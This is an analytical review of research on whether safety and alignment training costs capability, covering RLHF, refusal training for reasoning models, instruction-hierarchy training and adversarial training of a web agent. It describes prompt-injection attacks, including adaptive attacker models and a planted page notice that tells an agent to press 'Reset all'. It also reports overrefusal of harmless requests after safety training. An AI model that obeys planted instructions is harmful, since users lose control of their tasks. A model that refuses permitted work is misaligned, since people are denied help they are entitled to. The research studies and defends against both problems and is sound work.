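The term "alignment tax" became common with early chat models, when developers worried that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless would make them worse at everything else. The first measurements, from 2021 and 2022, showed losses in small models and some gains in large ones. More recently, researchers who trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests found losses large enough to cancel the benefit of the reasoning training.

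Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is robustness training in a fairly strict sense. Preference training fits the term more loosely, because most of it teaches a model to give answers that people like.

### The first measurements

The earliest of these tests changed only the prompt. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put a 4,600-word text in front of each task, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two Python coding tests, the text made small models worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language test, it lowered scores slightly at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions moved scores much more than the text did, so a small measured drop in scores can easily be a formatting effect.

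OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on human preferences to produce InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second would rate highly.

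Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

But scores fell on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and a French-to-English translation test. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning. The full objective was to maximise

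E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the predicted rating. π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the model as it was after learning to imitate the contractors. The β term penalises π for moving away from π₀. The γ term rewards π for predicting z, ordinary text from the original training data, so the model keeps training on that data.

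With the γ term, scores recovered at least partly on every affected benchmark. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, while scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's. Increasing β worked less well because it lowered the predicted ratings a lot and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores.

Anthropic reported a better result the same year, without mixing in any of the original training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes training models on two sets of preferences. For the first, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. For the second, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, which was then treated as the worse answer in training. After training on both sets, small models did worse than before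 on a wide range of benchmarks. The 13-billion-parameter and 52-billion-parameter models did better on zero-shot tests, which give no worked examples, and about as well as before on few-shot tests, which include some.

This difference suggests that preference training taught the large models to recognise what kind of answer a question needs, which worked examples would otherwise have shown them. If the training had added knowledge or reasoning ability, the models should have improved with examples too. Bai and colleagues similarly attribute a gain in programming to better instruction-following.

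The gain also can't be attributed to the harmlessness data, because the baseline model had received no preference training. The matched control would be a model trained only on the helpfulness preferences. Bai and colleagues trained such models and found them far easier to provoke into harmful answers.

GPT-3 and its contemporaries are obsolete, and the model size at which preference training began to improve capability instead of reducing it applies to models of that period. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could mislead anyone who extrapolated from it.

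### Is preference training safety research?

InstructGPT gives some support to classifying preference training as either capability research or safety research. Its developers concluded that preference training did more for users than a hundredfold increase in model size, with a small fraction of the computation used to train GPT-3, which sounds like a capability advance. Some of the other improvements look more like safety. On tasks that called for information from a supplied text only, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It was also less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more toxic when asked to be toxic, because the training put helpfulness to the user first and did not teach it to refuse.

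Ouyang and colleagues defended the work as alignment research. They argued that developers might never adopt a method with a high alignment tax, and would then have a reason to deploy capable but unaligned models. Preference training was also part of several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people. They acknowledged that work on current models doesn't directly address problems that would appear only in such systems.

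Critics within AI safety objected that preference training makes AI products more useful and profitable, and so speeds up the development of dangerous systems. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). He argued that harder alignment problems are difficult to work on until basic solutions are in place. He also thought the commercial effect was small, since imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted preference training anyway. Holding it back, he argued, would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. But he didn't think all progress on RLHF should count as progress on alignment.

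His claim about imitation is open to question. In OpenAI's tests, raters preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only to imitate contractors about 73% of the time. That is a large margin, though preferring a model in a rating task is not the same as paying for it. The claim that companies would have done it anyway is harder to check, and much of the disagreement depends on it.

The dispute matters less than it seems for interpreting benchmark scores. Even if Christiano is right that the research was worth doing, a higher score after preference training would still be poor evidence of safety, because better instruction-following can raise scores on many kinds of test. Ren and colleagues have measured how closely scores on preference benchmarks follow general capability.

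### What refusal training did to reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to refuse harmful requests. All three (s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B) started as the same ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, but learned to reason from different data.

Huang and colleagues compared two safety datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, each harmful question is paired with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. SafeChain, an earlier dataset, has long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. They used supervised fine-tuning, with five passes over 1,000 examples from each dataset. To measure safety, they asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection. The harmful score is the percentage of these questions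 that the model answered harmfully, according to an automatic moderator.

s1.1-32B was tested on three reasoning benchmarks. AIME24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
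| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model much more capable and likely to answer harmful questions. DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 31 points, to below that of the original chat model. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by seven points and only halved the harmful score. Its ten-point drop on AIME24 is three problems and could be chance, but it also lost 14 of 198 questions on GPQA and 21 problems on MATH500.

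For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report accuracy on GPQA only:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill: GPQA | Harmful score | LIMO: GPQA | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reasoning training | 55.6% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| Then SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% | 41.4% | 30.5% |

Huang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy after training on SafeChain but became no safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, or two questions, while its harmful score fell by nearly nine. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and was therefore familiar.

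The experiment also has no matched control. A model trained on 1,000 examples of a very short thought followed by an immediate answer may learn to stop thinking, whether or not the answer is a refusal. Training a copy of the model on harmless questions, answered after equally short thoughts, would show how much of the capability loss comes from the format.

### A change that can be positive or negative

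Researchers disagree about whether a safety tax is a loss by definition. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define it as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. With that definition, a gain would be a contradiction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, leave the direction open. If J(θ) is a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards, then

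reasoning change = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

safety tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

The tax is the number of points by which the reasoning score falls, or zero if the score rises. For s1.1-32B, the tax was 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain.

The signed change is a better number to report than the tax. Suppose a safety method has no effect on reasoning, but random variation raises the score two points in half of all runs and lowers it two points in the rest. The average change is zero, but the average tax is one point, because the formula counts every drop and sets every gain to zero.

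### Attempts to remove the tax

Huang and colleagues' suggestion about familiar text led to a more direct test. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model they were about to train restate each safety example in its own words. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the task without doing it, they used the original example instead. They then trained the model as usual.

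s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model above, started with an average score of 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary DirectRefusal training reduced this to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten examples reduced it to 48.7%. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewrites. On two other safety datasets, rewriting recovered 3.4 and 21.2 points of reasoning accuracy, but the model still ended well below its starting level.

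In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. This comes close to the missing control, since the harmful questions and the refusals stayed the same in substance. It indicates that much of the accuracy loss comes from how the examples are written. Rewriting may also have lengthened DirectRefusal's very short thoughts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar wording from the effect of teaching the model not to think.

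One version did score higher on reasoning than the starting model. Xie and colleagues trained it on the rewritten examples with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Average reasoning accuracy rose 1.4 points to 59.2%, and the safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. Nearly all of the reasoning gain came from GPQA, where the model got about ten more of the 198 questions right. That is a gain of about five points, on a score with a margin of error of about seven points either way. QLoRA training on the original examples also raised GPQA by about seven questions while leaving the safety scores unchanged, so the reasoning gain is probably noise. More usefully, the model learned to refuse with no measurable loss of reasoning.

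Sun and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during reinforcement learning. Their method, SAVeR², first shows the model 100 examples of reasoning about safety. It then rewards the model for assessing whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and giving useful advice when it refuses. The training also includes mathematics, programming and general reasoning tasks, so each step produces one proposed change to the weights for safety, gₛ, and another for reasoning, gᵣ. If they conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

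new gₛ = gₛ − [ min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖² ] gᵣ

For example, in a model with two weights, suppose the safety change is (1, −1) and the reasoning change is (0, 1). They move the second weight in opposite directions, and gₛ·gᵣ is −1. The formula turns the safety change into (1, 0), which no longer moves the second weight. The new safety change is guaranteed not to harm the reasoning objective only if the steps are very small, and only on the reasoning tasks in the training data. Real steps have a finite size, so small losses can still build up.

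Average safety scores rose a great deal, and average general ability hardly moved:

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0% | 82.7% | 45.9% | 47.4% | +1.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.0% | 92.8% | 65.5% | 64.8% | −0.7 |
| 14 billion | 65.8% | 94.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | +0.5 |

General ability rose on some tests and fell on others, as would be expected from noise. Most of the smallest model's gain came from HumanEval, a programming test on which it solved 11 more tasks out of 164. It solved ten fewer problems on MATH500. Even if the programming gain is real, it may have come from the programming tasks in the training rather than the safety rewards. When Sun and colleagues left the reasoning tasks out of the 7-billion-parameter model's training, it scored lower in mathematics and programming.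 On a 671-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 86.6% to 85.3%.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with invented documents about AI systems behaving well making up about 1% of the training text. Before post-training, the model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% without the documents. After post-training, average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks were two to four points lower than without the documents. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but in one version the score on ARC Easy, a school science test, fell from 85% to 74%. A few scores rose by a point or two. The team couldn't measure the variation between runs because training from scratch was too expensive to repeat.

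None of these papers shows a gain over the starting model that clearly exceeds noise. The best results are changes close to zero, which is still much better than a loss of 31 points.

Reasoning benchmarks also don't measure whether safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues gave their models harmless requests that sound dangerous. The starting model answered all of them, but after DirectRefusal training it answered only about half. Ten training examples were enough to produce both most of the safety gain and this overrefusal. In SAVeR², training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 5% to 48%, and adding harmless examples to the training reduced it only to 22%.

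### Why the two kinds of training move scores differently

Preference training and refusal training reward different things. Raters comparing two answers to an ordinary request usually pick the one that better fulfills it. Benchmarks also reward doing what was asked, so training a model to please raters often improves its benchmark scores. There are exceptions. InstructGPT, for example, got worse at translation and reading comprehension, which the raters' requests gave it little chance to practice.

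Refusal training doesn't reward solving problems. Every DirectRefusal example ends in a refusal, so a model can fit the data perfectly while getting worse at mathematics. The short, fixed thoughts in the examples probably do further damage by teaching the model to skip the reasoning it needs for hard problems. SAVeR² and InstructGPT's γ term both deal with this by adding a reward for ordinary ability.

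Bai and colleagues' data show that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict sharply. A model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data solved most of the problem, especially in larger models.

The models also had different starting points, which may explain as much as the difference in rewards does. GPT-3 and Anthropic's early models had received almost no training in following instructions, so almost any such training could raise their scores. The reasoning models had already learned to follow instructions and had then trained intensively on problems much like those in the benchmarks, so more post-training could raise their scores only slightly but could lower them a lot. None of these studies gave both kinds of training to copies of the same model, so they can't separate the effect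 of the reward from the effect of the starting point.

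## A chat model trained to rank conflicting instructions

Preference training and refusal training both change a model's behaviour in many ways, so it is hard to tell which change moved a score. Instruction hierarchy training has the narrower aim of teaching a model whose instruction to follow when two conflict, which makes it the most direct test of instruction tracking so far. The best-documented case is an experiment OpenAI published in March 2026 on GPT-5-Mini, one of its smaller chat models. The training made the model much better at resisting conflicting instructions and barely changed its science and maths scores, but its scores for ordinary chat fell somewhat.

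### Whose instruction counts

A chat model reads messages from several sources together. The company that runs the model writes the system message, the builder of an application writes the developer message, and the person typing writes the user message. Tool messages contain the output of search engines and other programs. Models often give all of this text the same priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an OpenAI paper, identified this as a main reason why attacks on them work and proposed ranking messages by source. Training GPT-3.5 to follow the ranking made it much more resistant to attacks, with "minimal degradations on standard capabilities". OpenAI later added the developer level, so the order from highest to lowest priority is now system, developer, user, tool.

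Some high-ranking instructions can still be overridden. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. For example, the model should avoid abusive language by default, but it should generally comply if a user asks to be roasted.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turned the ranking into a rule about sets of replies. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and work down from the highest rank. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

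Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any reply in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they have none

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer message tells the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user asks for just the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. Suppose the user also wants the reply in French, and that only four replies are possible: the answer or a hint, each in English or French.

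| Instruction | Replies that satisfy it | Replies still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: don't give away the answer | Hint in English, hint in French | Hint in English, hint in French |
| User: just give the answer | Answer in English, answer in French | No overlap, so no change |
| User: reply in French | Answer in French, hint in French | Hint in French |

The model should therefore give a hint in French. The table treats each instruction separately because Guo and colleagues want the model to ignore only the instructions that conflict. If C covered the user's whole message, only the answer in French would satisfy it. No response could then satisfy both C and the developer's instruction, so the model would also ignore the harmless request for French.

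The allowed set never becomes empty, so a conflict alone is never a reason to abandon the conversation. The rule is less clear about tool messages. Suppose a user asks for a summary, and a web page contains an instruction that every summary mention its newsletter. One reply could satisfy both, so the rule, taken literally, requires the model to mention the newsletter. But OpenAI classes tool messages as untrusted, so the model presumably has to read the user's request as ruling out unrequested additions.

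### Easy tasks with hard conflicts

IH-Challenge is a dataset for reinforcement learning, and its design addresses several ways in which this kind of training can go wrong.

A model may fail because a task is too hard, which teaches it nothing about ranking instructions, so the underlying tasks are easy. Examples include producing valid JSON (a standard data format), including the word "kiwi", or keeping a PIN secret. Some tasks combine two to six of these requirements, and others ask the model to find an item in a message and report it in a fixed format. The tasks must also stay easy when an attacker writes the competing message. Otherwise the attacker could win by turning a simple counting problem into one with thousands of words to count.

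Another problem is bad grading. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the system message asked for a label in lower case and the developer message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but a language model acting as judge ruled that the attack had succeeded. Each IH-Challenge task instead comes with a short Python program that checks the reply. Guo and colleagues could write these programs in advance because the correct behaviour depends only on the higher-priority instruction, whatever the attacker writes.

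A model could also learn to refuse everything, since a refusal always passes when the task is to keep a PIN secret. One group of tasks therefore contains harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. In one such task, the system message tells the model to protect its PIN, and the user asks for a dummy four-digit number for testing.

A language model drafts each task's higher-priority instruction, checking program, and sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues discard any task whose program misjudges the samples and review the rest by hand. An attacking model writes the competing message during training. As in SecPO, it revises the message after seeing the current defending model's answer and how it scored. The defending model then trains on the final message. The attacking model's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist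 because it revises them against a defending model that keeps improving.

Guo and colleagues also mixed in a small set of general-capability tasks, such as tool use and writing, to prevent losses elsewhere. InstructGPT's training included ordinary text for the same reason.

### What changed in GPT-5-Mini

Training raised the model's average robustness, roughly the share of conflicts in which it follows the higher-priority instruction, from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks. One of the tests used 127 paid workers, who could revise their attacks after seeing them fail. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). With a safety policy in its system message, the trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the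 original. But when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model specifically against the trained model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust, with conflicts between system and user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust, without conflicts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| System IFEval | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
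| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

OpenAI's announcement lists the last four results under the heading "No capability regressions". That is fair for science and mathematics, though the gain on AIME is less than a third of one problem and so isn't evidence of improvement. But the heading doesn't fit chat win rate and user preference, which fell by five and six points. Guo and colleagues call these falls slight regressions. They don't report sample sizes or margins of error for the two scores, so the falls could be due to chance.

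The chat win rate doesn't fit the instruction-tracking explanation well, because Guo and colleagues present it as a measure of instruction-following. It is based on a private set of economically valuable questions, chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations. The model improved on System IFEval, a different measure of instruction-following. A likely reason for the difference is that System IFEval tests whether a reply meets precise requirements, while the win rate compares whole answers. The IH-Challenge programs also check for precise requirements and give no extra credit for a useful or well-written reply. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes later OpenAI training that rewards defending models for completing their original task as well as for resisting the attack.

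Leaving out the tasks that punish overrefusal raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, and the safety score also rose slightly. But the score for avoiding overrefusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who looked only at robustness and safety would have chosen the less useful model.

### Better tracking or familiar tasks?

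A general gain in capability doesn't explain the rise in robustness well. Science and mathematics scores hardly moved, and the chat scores fell. Guo and colleagues also tested the model on TensorTrust, which comes from an online game about guarding an access code, with and without conflicting instructions. Its score fell by one point without conflicts and rose by eight with them, so the model must have become better at handling conflicts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that TensorTrust resembles some of the training tasks, but robustness also rose on most benchmarks that don't resemble them.

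IH-Challenge also tested an old defence that repeats the higher-priority instruction after the competing message, similar to the repeated-request defence in AgentDojo. This made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. After the model was trained on IH-Challenge, reminders and other add-on defences gave little extra robustness and further reduced capability, and sometimes they reduced robustness too. This is only weak evidence that the trained model keeps track of its instructions. Such a model would need reminders less, but a model that is already right 94% of the time also has less room to improve.

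The gain on System IFEval is harder to interpret. IFEval is a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of highlighted sections. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) created the system version by moving the requirements into the system message and leaving the basic task in the user message. Guo and colleagues list the result as robustness, but it is closer to a clean score because the two messages don't conflict in the original design. If OpenAI used all 541 prompts, a four-point gain is about 22 prompts, which is probably more than chance.

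Instruction tracking could produce this gain, and so could benchmark overlap. Guo and colleagues describe one group of their training tasks as "IFEval-like", and those tasks also put simple, checkable requirements in a higher-priority message. Mu and colleagues found that a model's ability to follow requirements in the user message doesn't always carry over to the system message, and that specific training can help. GPT-5-Mini may just have had practice looking for requirements there. The added capability tasks may also have offset losses that the hierarchy training would otherwise have caused.

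The matched control would be a copy of GPT-5-Mini trained on the same easy tasks and capability tasks, with no conflicting messages. Guo and colleagues don't report one, but a similar experiment on smaller models includes this kind of control.

### The same training without the conflicts

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues built a dataset called VerIH from 7,192 examples of ordinary instruction-following (*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, 2025). Each example has a requirement in the system message, a task in the user message and a program that checks the requirement. They had another language model rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system message. For example, one system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user wants a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. The rewrite adds a request for no special formatting.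 They prompt the model being trained to think about how the two messages relate before it answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward replies that pass the check.

As a control, Zheng and colleagues trained copies of the models on the same number of examples without conflicting instructions. The table compares the versions on IFBench, which tests ordinary instruction-following with unfamiliar kinds of requirements, and on the conflicting cases in IHEval, an instruction hierarchy benchmark. All versions had the prompt about comparing messages.

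| Model | IFBench: before | Control | VerIH | IHEval conflicts: before | Control | VerIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 39.4% | 46.0% | 34.3% | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 35.2% | 38.2% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.3% | 48.4% | 44.8% | 47.8% | 53.0% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 19.1% | 29.9% | 33.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% | 38.3% |

On IFBench, VerIH raised scores by an average of 11.3 points and the control raised them by 9.0, so about 80% of the improvement in ordinary instruction-following appeared without any conflicts in the training data. The remaining 2.3 points could be noise, since the percentages correspond to a test of 335 instructions, and 2.3 points is about eight of them. On Qwen3-14B, the control scored higher than VerIH.

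VerIH raised scores on the IHEval conflicts by an average of 19.1 points, compared with 5.7 for the control. Training on conflicts clearly taught the models something about them that ordinary practice did not. For Qwen3-8B, retention on IHEval, measured with conflicts in place of attacks, was 52% before training, 61% with the control and 71% with VerIH.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with random rewards, because earlier research found that these can sometimes improve Qwen models. Its scores on both tests fell below the untrained model's, so extra reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gains.

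The Qwen models' scores on MMLU and MATH-500 in the table all moved by less than two points, so their general ability changed little. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which had been trained mainly on mathematics, gained nearly five points on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues don't report a control for that score, but the model may have had more to gain from any practice in following instructions because its earlier training was narrow.

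### Marking the source of every word

Another way to improve tracking is to change how the model receives its messages. Chat models usually mark the start and end of each message, so only a few tokens show where the text came from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, marked every token. Their method takes the vector (list of numbers) that represents each token and adds a second vector for its source:

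input vector = token vector + source vector

The model learns four source vectors during supervised fine-tuning, one each for system text, user text, outside data and its own output. Wu and colleagues trained models with and without these vectors on the same data, so the models without them are a good matched control.

For a model trained on ordinary instructions with no attacks, the source vectors raised average resistance to planted instructions from 50.8% to 66.4% on the familiar types of attack. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model, fell only slightly, from 72.8% to 72.1%. More practice can't explain the improvement in resistance.

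In another set of experiments, the AlpacaEval score did rise, by about four points with hierarchy training data and about ten points for a different model trained on ordinary chat data. This is the most direct evidence that helping a model separate its sources can improve its ordinary work, but it may not be reliable. Mu and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which may have differed slightly from the original, on four base models. It tended to help a little, sometimes made results worse, and gave no clear improvement on the two benchmarks with many hostile messages.

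Wu and colleagues also found a model that appeared safe because it was weak. In tests of whether models keep their system message confidential, the model that scored as most robust had been trained on ordinary chat data without any attacks. It followed instructions so poorly that, even when misled, it sometimes revealed only part of the message, which the test counted as a successful defense. Command-R+ had a low attack success rate on AgentDojo for a similar reason.

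### Conflicts that look nothing like the tests

The VerIH control separates the effect of practice from the effect of conflicts, but both versions trained on the same kinds of requirements that IFEval tests. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues avoided most of this overlap in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026). They started with 99 small text-processing instructions and paired each one with every other. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user message inside a pair of tags, and the user message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response puts the user's instruction inside the tags instead of following it. A program computes a right and a wrong answer for each pair, and preference training teaches the model to favour the right one. After removing unsuitable pairs, they had 9,544 examples, none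 of which resembles a normal request.

They measured retention, which they call the conflict resistance rate, on four instruction hierarchy benchmarks. It rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it, including on tests with tool results and other languages. The average clean score over eight benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. The eight included IFEval, GPQA and conflict-free versions of the four hierarchy benchmarks.

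This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to rank instructions from unfamiliar tasks, and it suggests that the skill adds little to ordinary scores. If better tracking were the main cause of the clean gains on System IFEval and IFBench, similar gains should have appeared here, so practice with checkable requirements is a better explanation. In a few cases, though, models trained on these and other conflicts did better with a conflict than without one, a sign of excessive caution. Nobody has tested the models against attacks designed for them.

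### Longer and more cluttered conversations

Most of these clean benchmarks use short requests, but instruction tracking should help most in long or cluttered conversations. A test by Mu and colleagues provides some evidence for this. It puts 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of unrelated tasks between the system message and the real request. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 after IH-Challenge, so its failures fell by more than half. An attacker could distract a model this way, but a long conversation that changes subject could have a similar effect.

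The other result comes from IHEval's multi-turn conversations. After VerIH training, Qwen3-8B's score on them rose from 87.9% to 92.3% when instructions didn't conflict and from 40.6% to 84.5% when they did, although all the training examples had only one turn. Zheng and colleagues don't give the control's score on these conversations, so the gain of about four points without conflicts could still come from ordinary practice.

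## A web agent trained against an attacker in a simulated web

IH-Challenge used deliberately easy tasks, so GPT-5-Mini got little practice at ordinary work while it learned to rank instructions. AdvSim2Real, published in October 2026, trains a web agent on whole tasks, many of them under attack, so the agent's skill and its resistance to attack can improve together. Hashmi and colleagues report enough intermediate results to partly separate the two improvements.

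### The simulated web

The agent is Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and it never visits a real website during training. When it clicks a button or fills in a field, a second language model, WebWorld-14B, predicts the next page. Researchers call such a simulator a world model. It can produce a page for any task, including one an attacker wants to alter, without anyone building the site. Hashmi and colleagues kept the simulator frozen, so every version of the agent faced the same one.

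The test has 150 form-filling tasks, and each page contains the records and rules that determine the right entries. In some tasks, the agent must find the cheapest item that meets every condition. In others, it must calculate an invoice total after discount and tax, or make several corrections in a set order, followed by a review. Every form also has two fields that must stay unchanged and two buttons, "Save draft" and "Reset all", that the agent must never press. The agent has 12 actions to finish. A third language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent completed the task.

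The attacker can add one notice to a page during each run. In one example, the attacker used the notice to tell the agent to press "Reset all". The untrained agent pressed it and failed the task. The trained agent had the notice on its page for five actions, never pressed the button, and completed the form. The attacker aims only to stop the agent from completing the task, so the study measures the attacked score and has no attack success rate.

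### Practice, then attacks

The first stage has three rounds and no attacks. A task-writing model proposes forms, the agent tries each one several times, and training rewards the task writer for tasks that the agent completes about half the time. If p is the share of successful attempts, the reward before a penalty for repetitive tasks is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This value is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. Tasks at either extreme teach the agent nothing, so if the set of tasks were fixed, more of them would become useless as the agent improved.

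The second stage freezes the task writer and adds an attacker that learns, again for three rounds. The simplest reward would credit the attacker for every failed run, but the agent often fails without any interference. Hashmi and colleagues instead reward what they call a success flip. They first run the agent several times with no attack and save the runs. The attacker writes an injection and chooses a step. The system then replays each saved run up to that step, inserts the injection and lets the agent continue. The attacker's reward is

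(successful clean runs that fail after the injection) / (successful clean runs) − penalty for repetitive attacks

Suppose the agent succeeds in four of six clean runs, and the injection makes three of those four fail. The reward is then 3/4 before the penalty, because the two runs that failed without the injection don't count. If every failure counted, an injection with no effect would still earn 2/6.

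The success flip is still an imperfect measure. The agent's choices are partly random, so a replayed run can fail by chance. When Hashmi and colleagues compared clean and attacked test runs of the same task, 29.1% of the pairs went from success to failure and 5.5% went from failure to success, which gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes. The reward also doesn't check that the task is still possible. In some runs, an injected warning led the simulator to show a "Submission blocked" notice when the agent clicked the submit button. The agent reported this to the user, and the judge marked the run as a failure, though it is hard to see what else the agent should have done.

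In this stage, about half of the agent's training tasks contain new attacks, about a quarter contain attacks from earlier rounds, and about a quarter are clean. The agent earns +1 for completing a task, 0 for failing but avoiding a specific action the attacker wanted, and −1 for any other failure, so it can't do well by giving up whenever a page looks suspicious. The agent also keeps practising ordinary form-filling throughout.

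### Where the gains came from

Hashmi and colleagues also trained an agent with the second stage alone, so there are four versions to compare. The attacked score is the average over three attackers saved during the second stage of the full training.

| Training | Clean score | Attacked score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.89% | 48.07% | 64.2% |
| Attack-free stage only | 79.33% | 54.34% | 68.5% |
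| Adversarial stage only | 76.67% | 57.04% | 74.4% |
| Both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 70.7% |

The full training raised the clean score by 6.44 points and the attacked score by 9.41. Retention, the attacked score divided by the clean score, rose from 64.2% to 70.7%, so the agent became harder to disrupt. If retention had stayed at 64.2%, the new clean score of 81.33% would still have raised the attacked score to 0.642 × 81.33, or 52.2%. The better clean score therefore accounts for about 4.1 of the 9.41 points, and higher retention accounts for the other 5.3.

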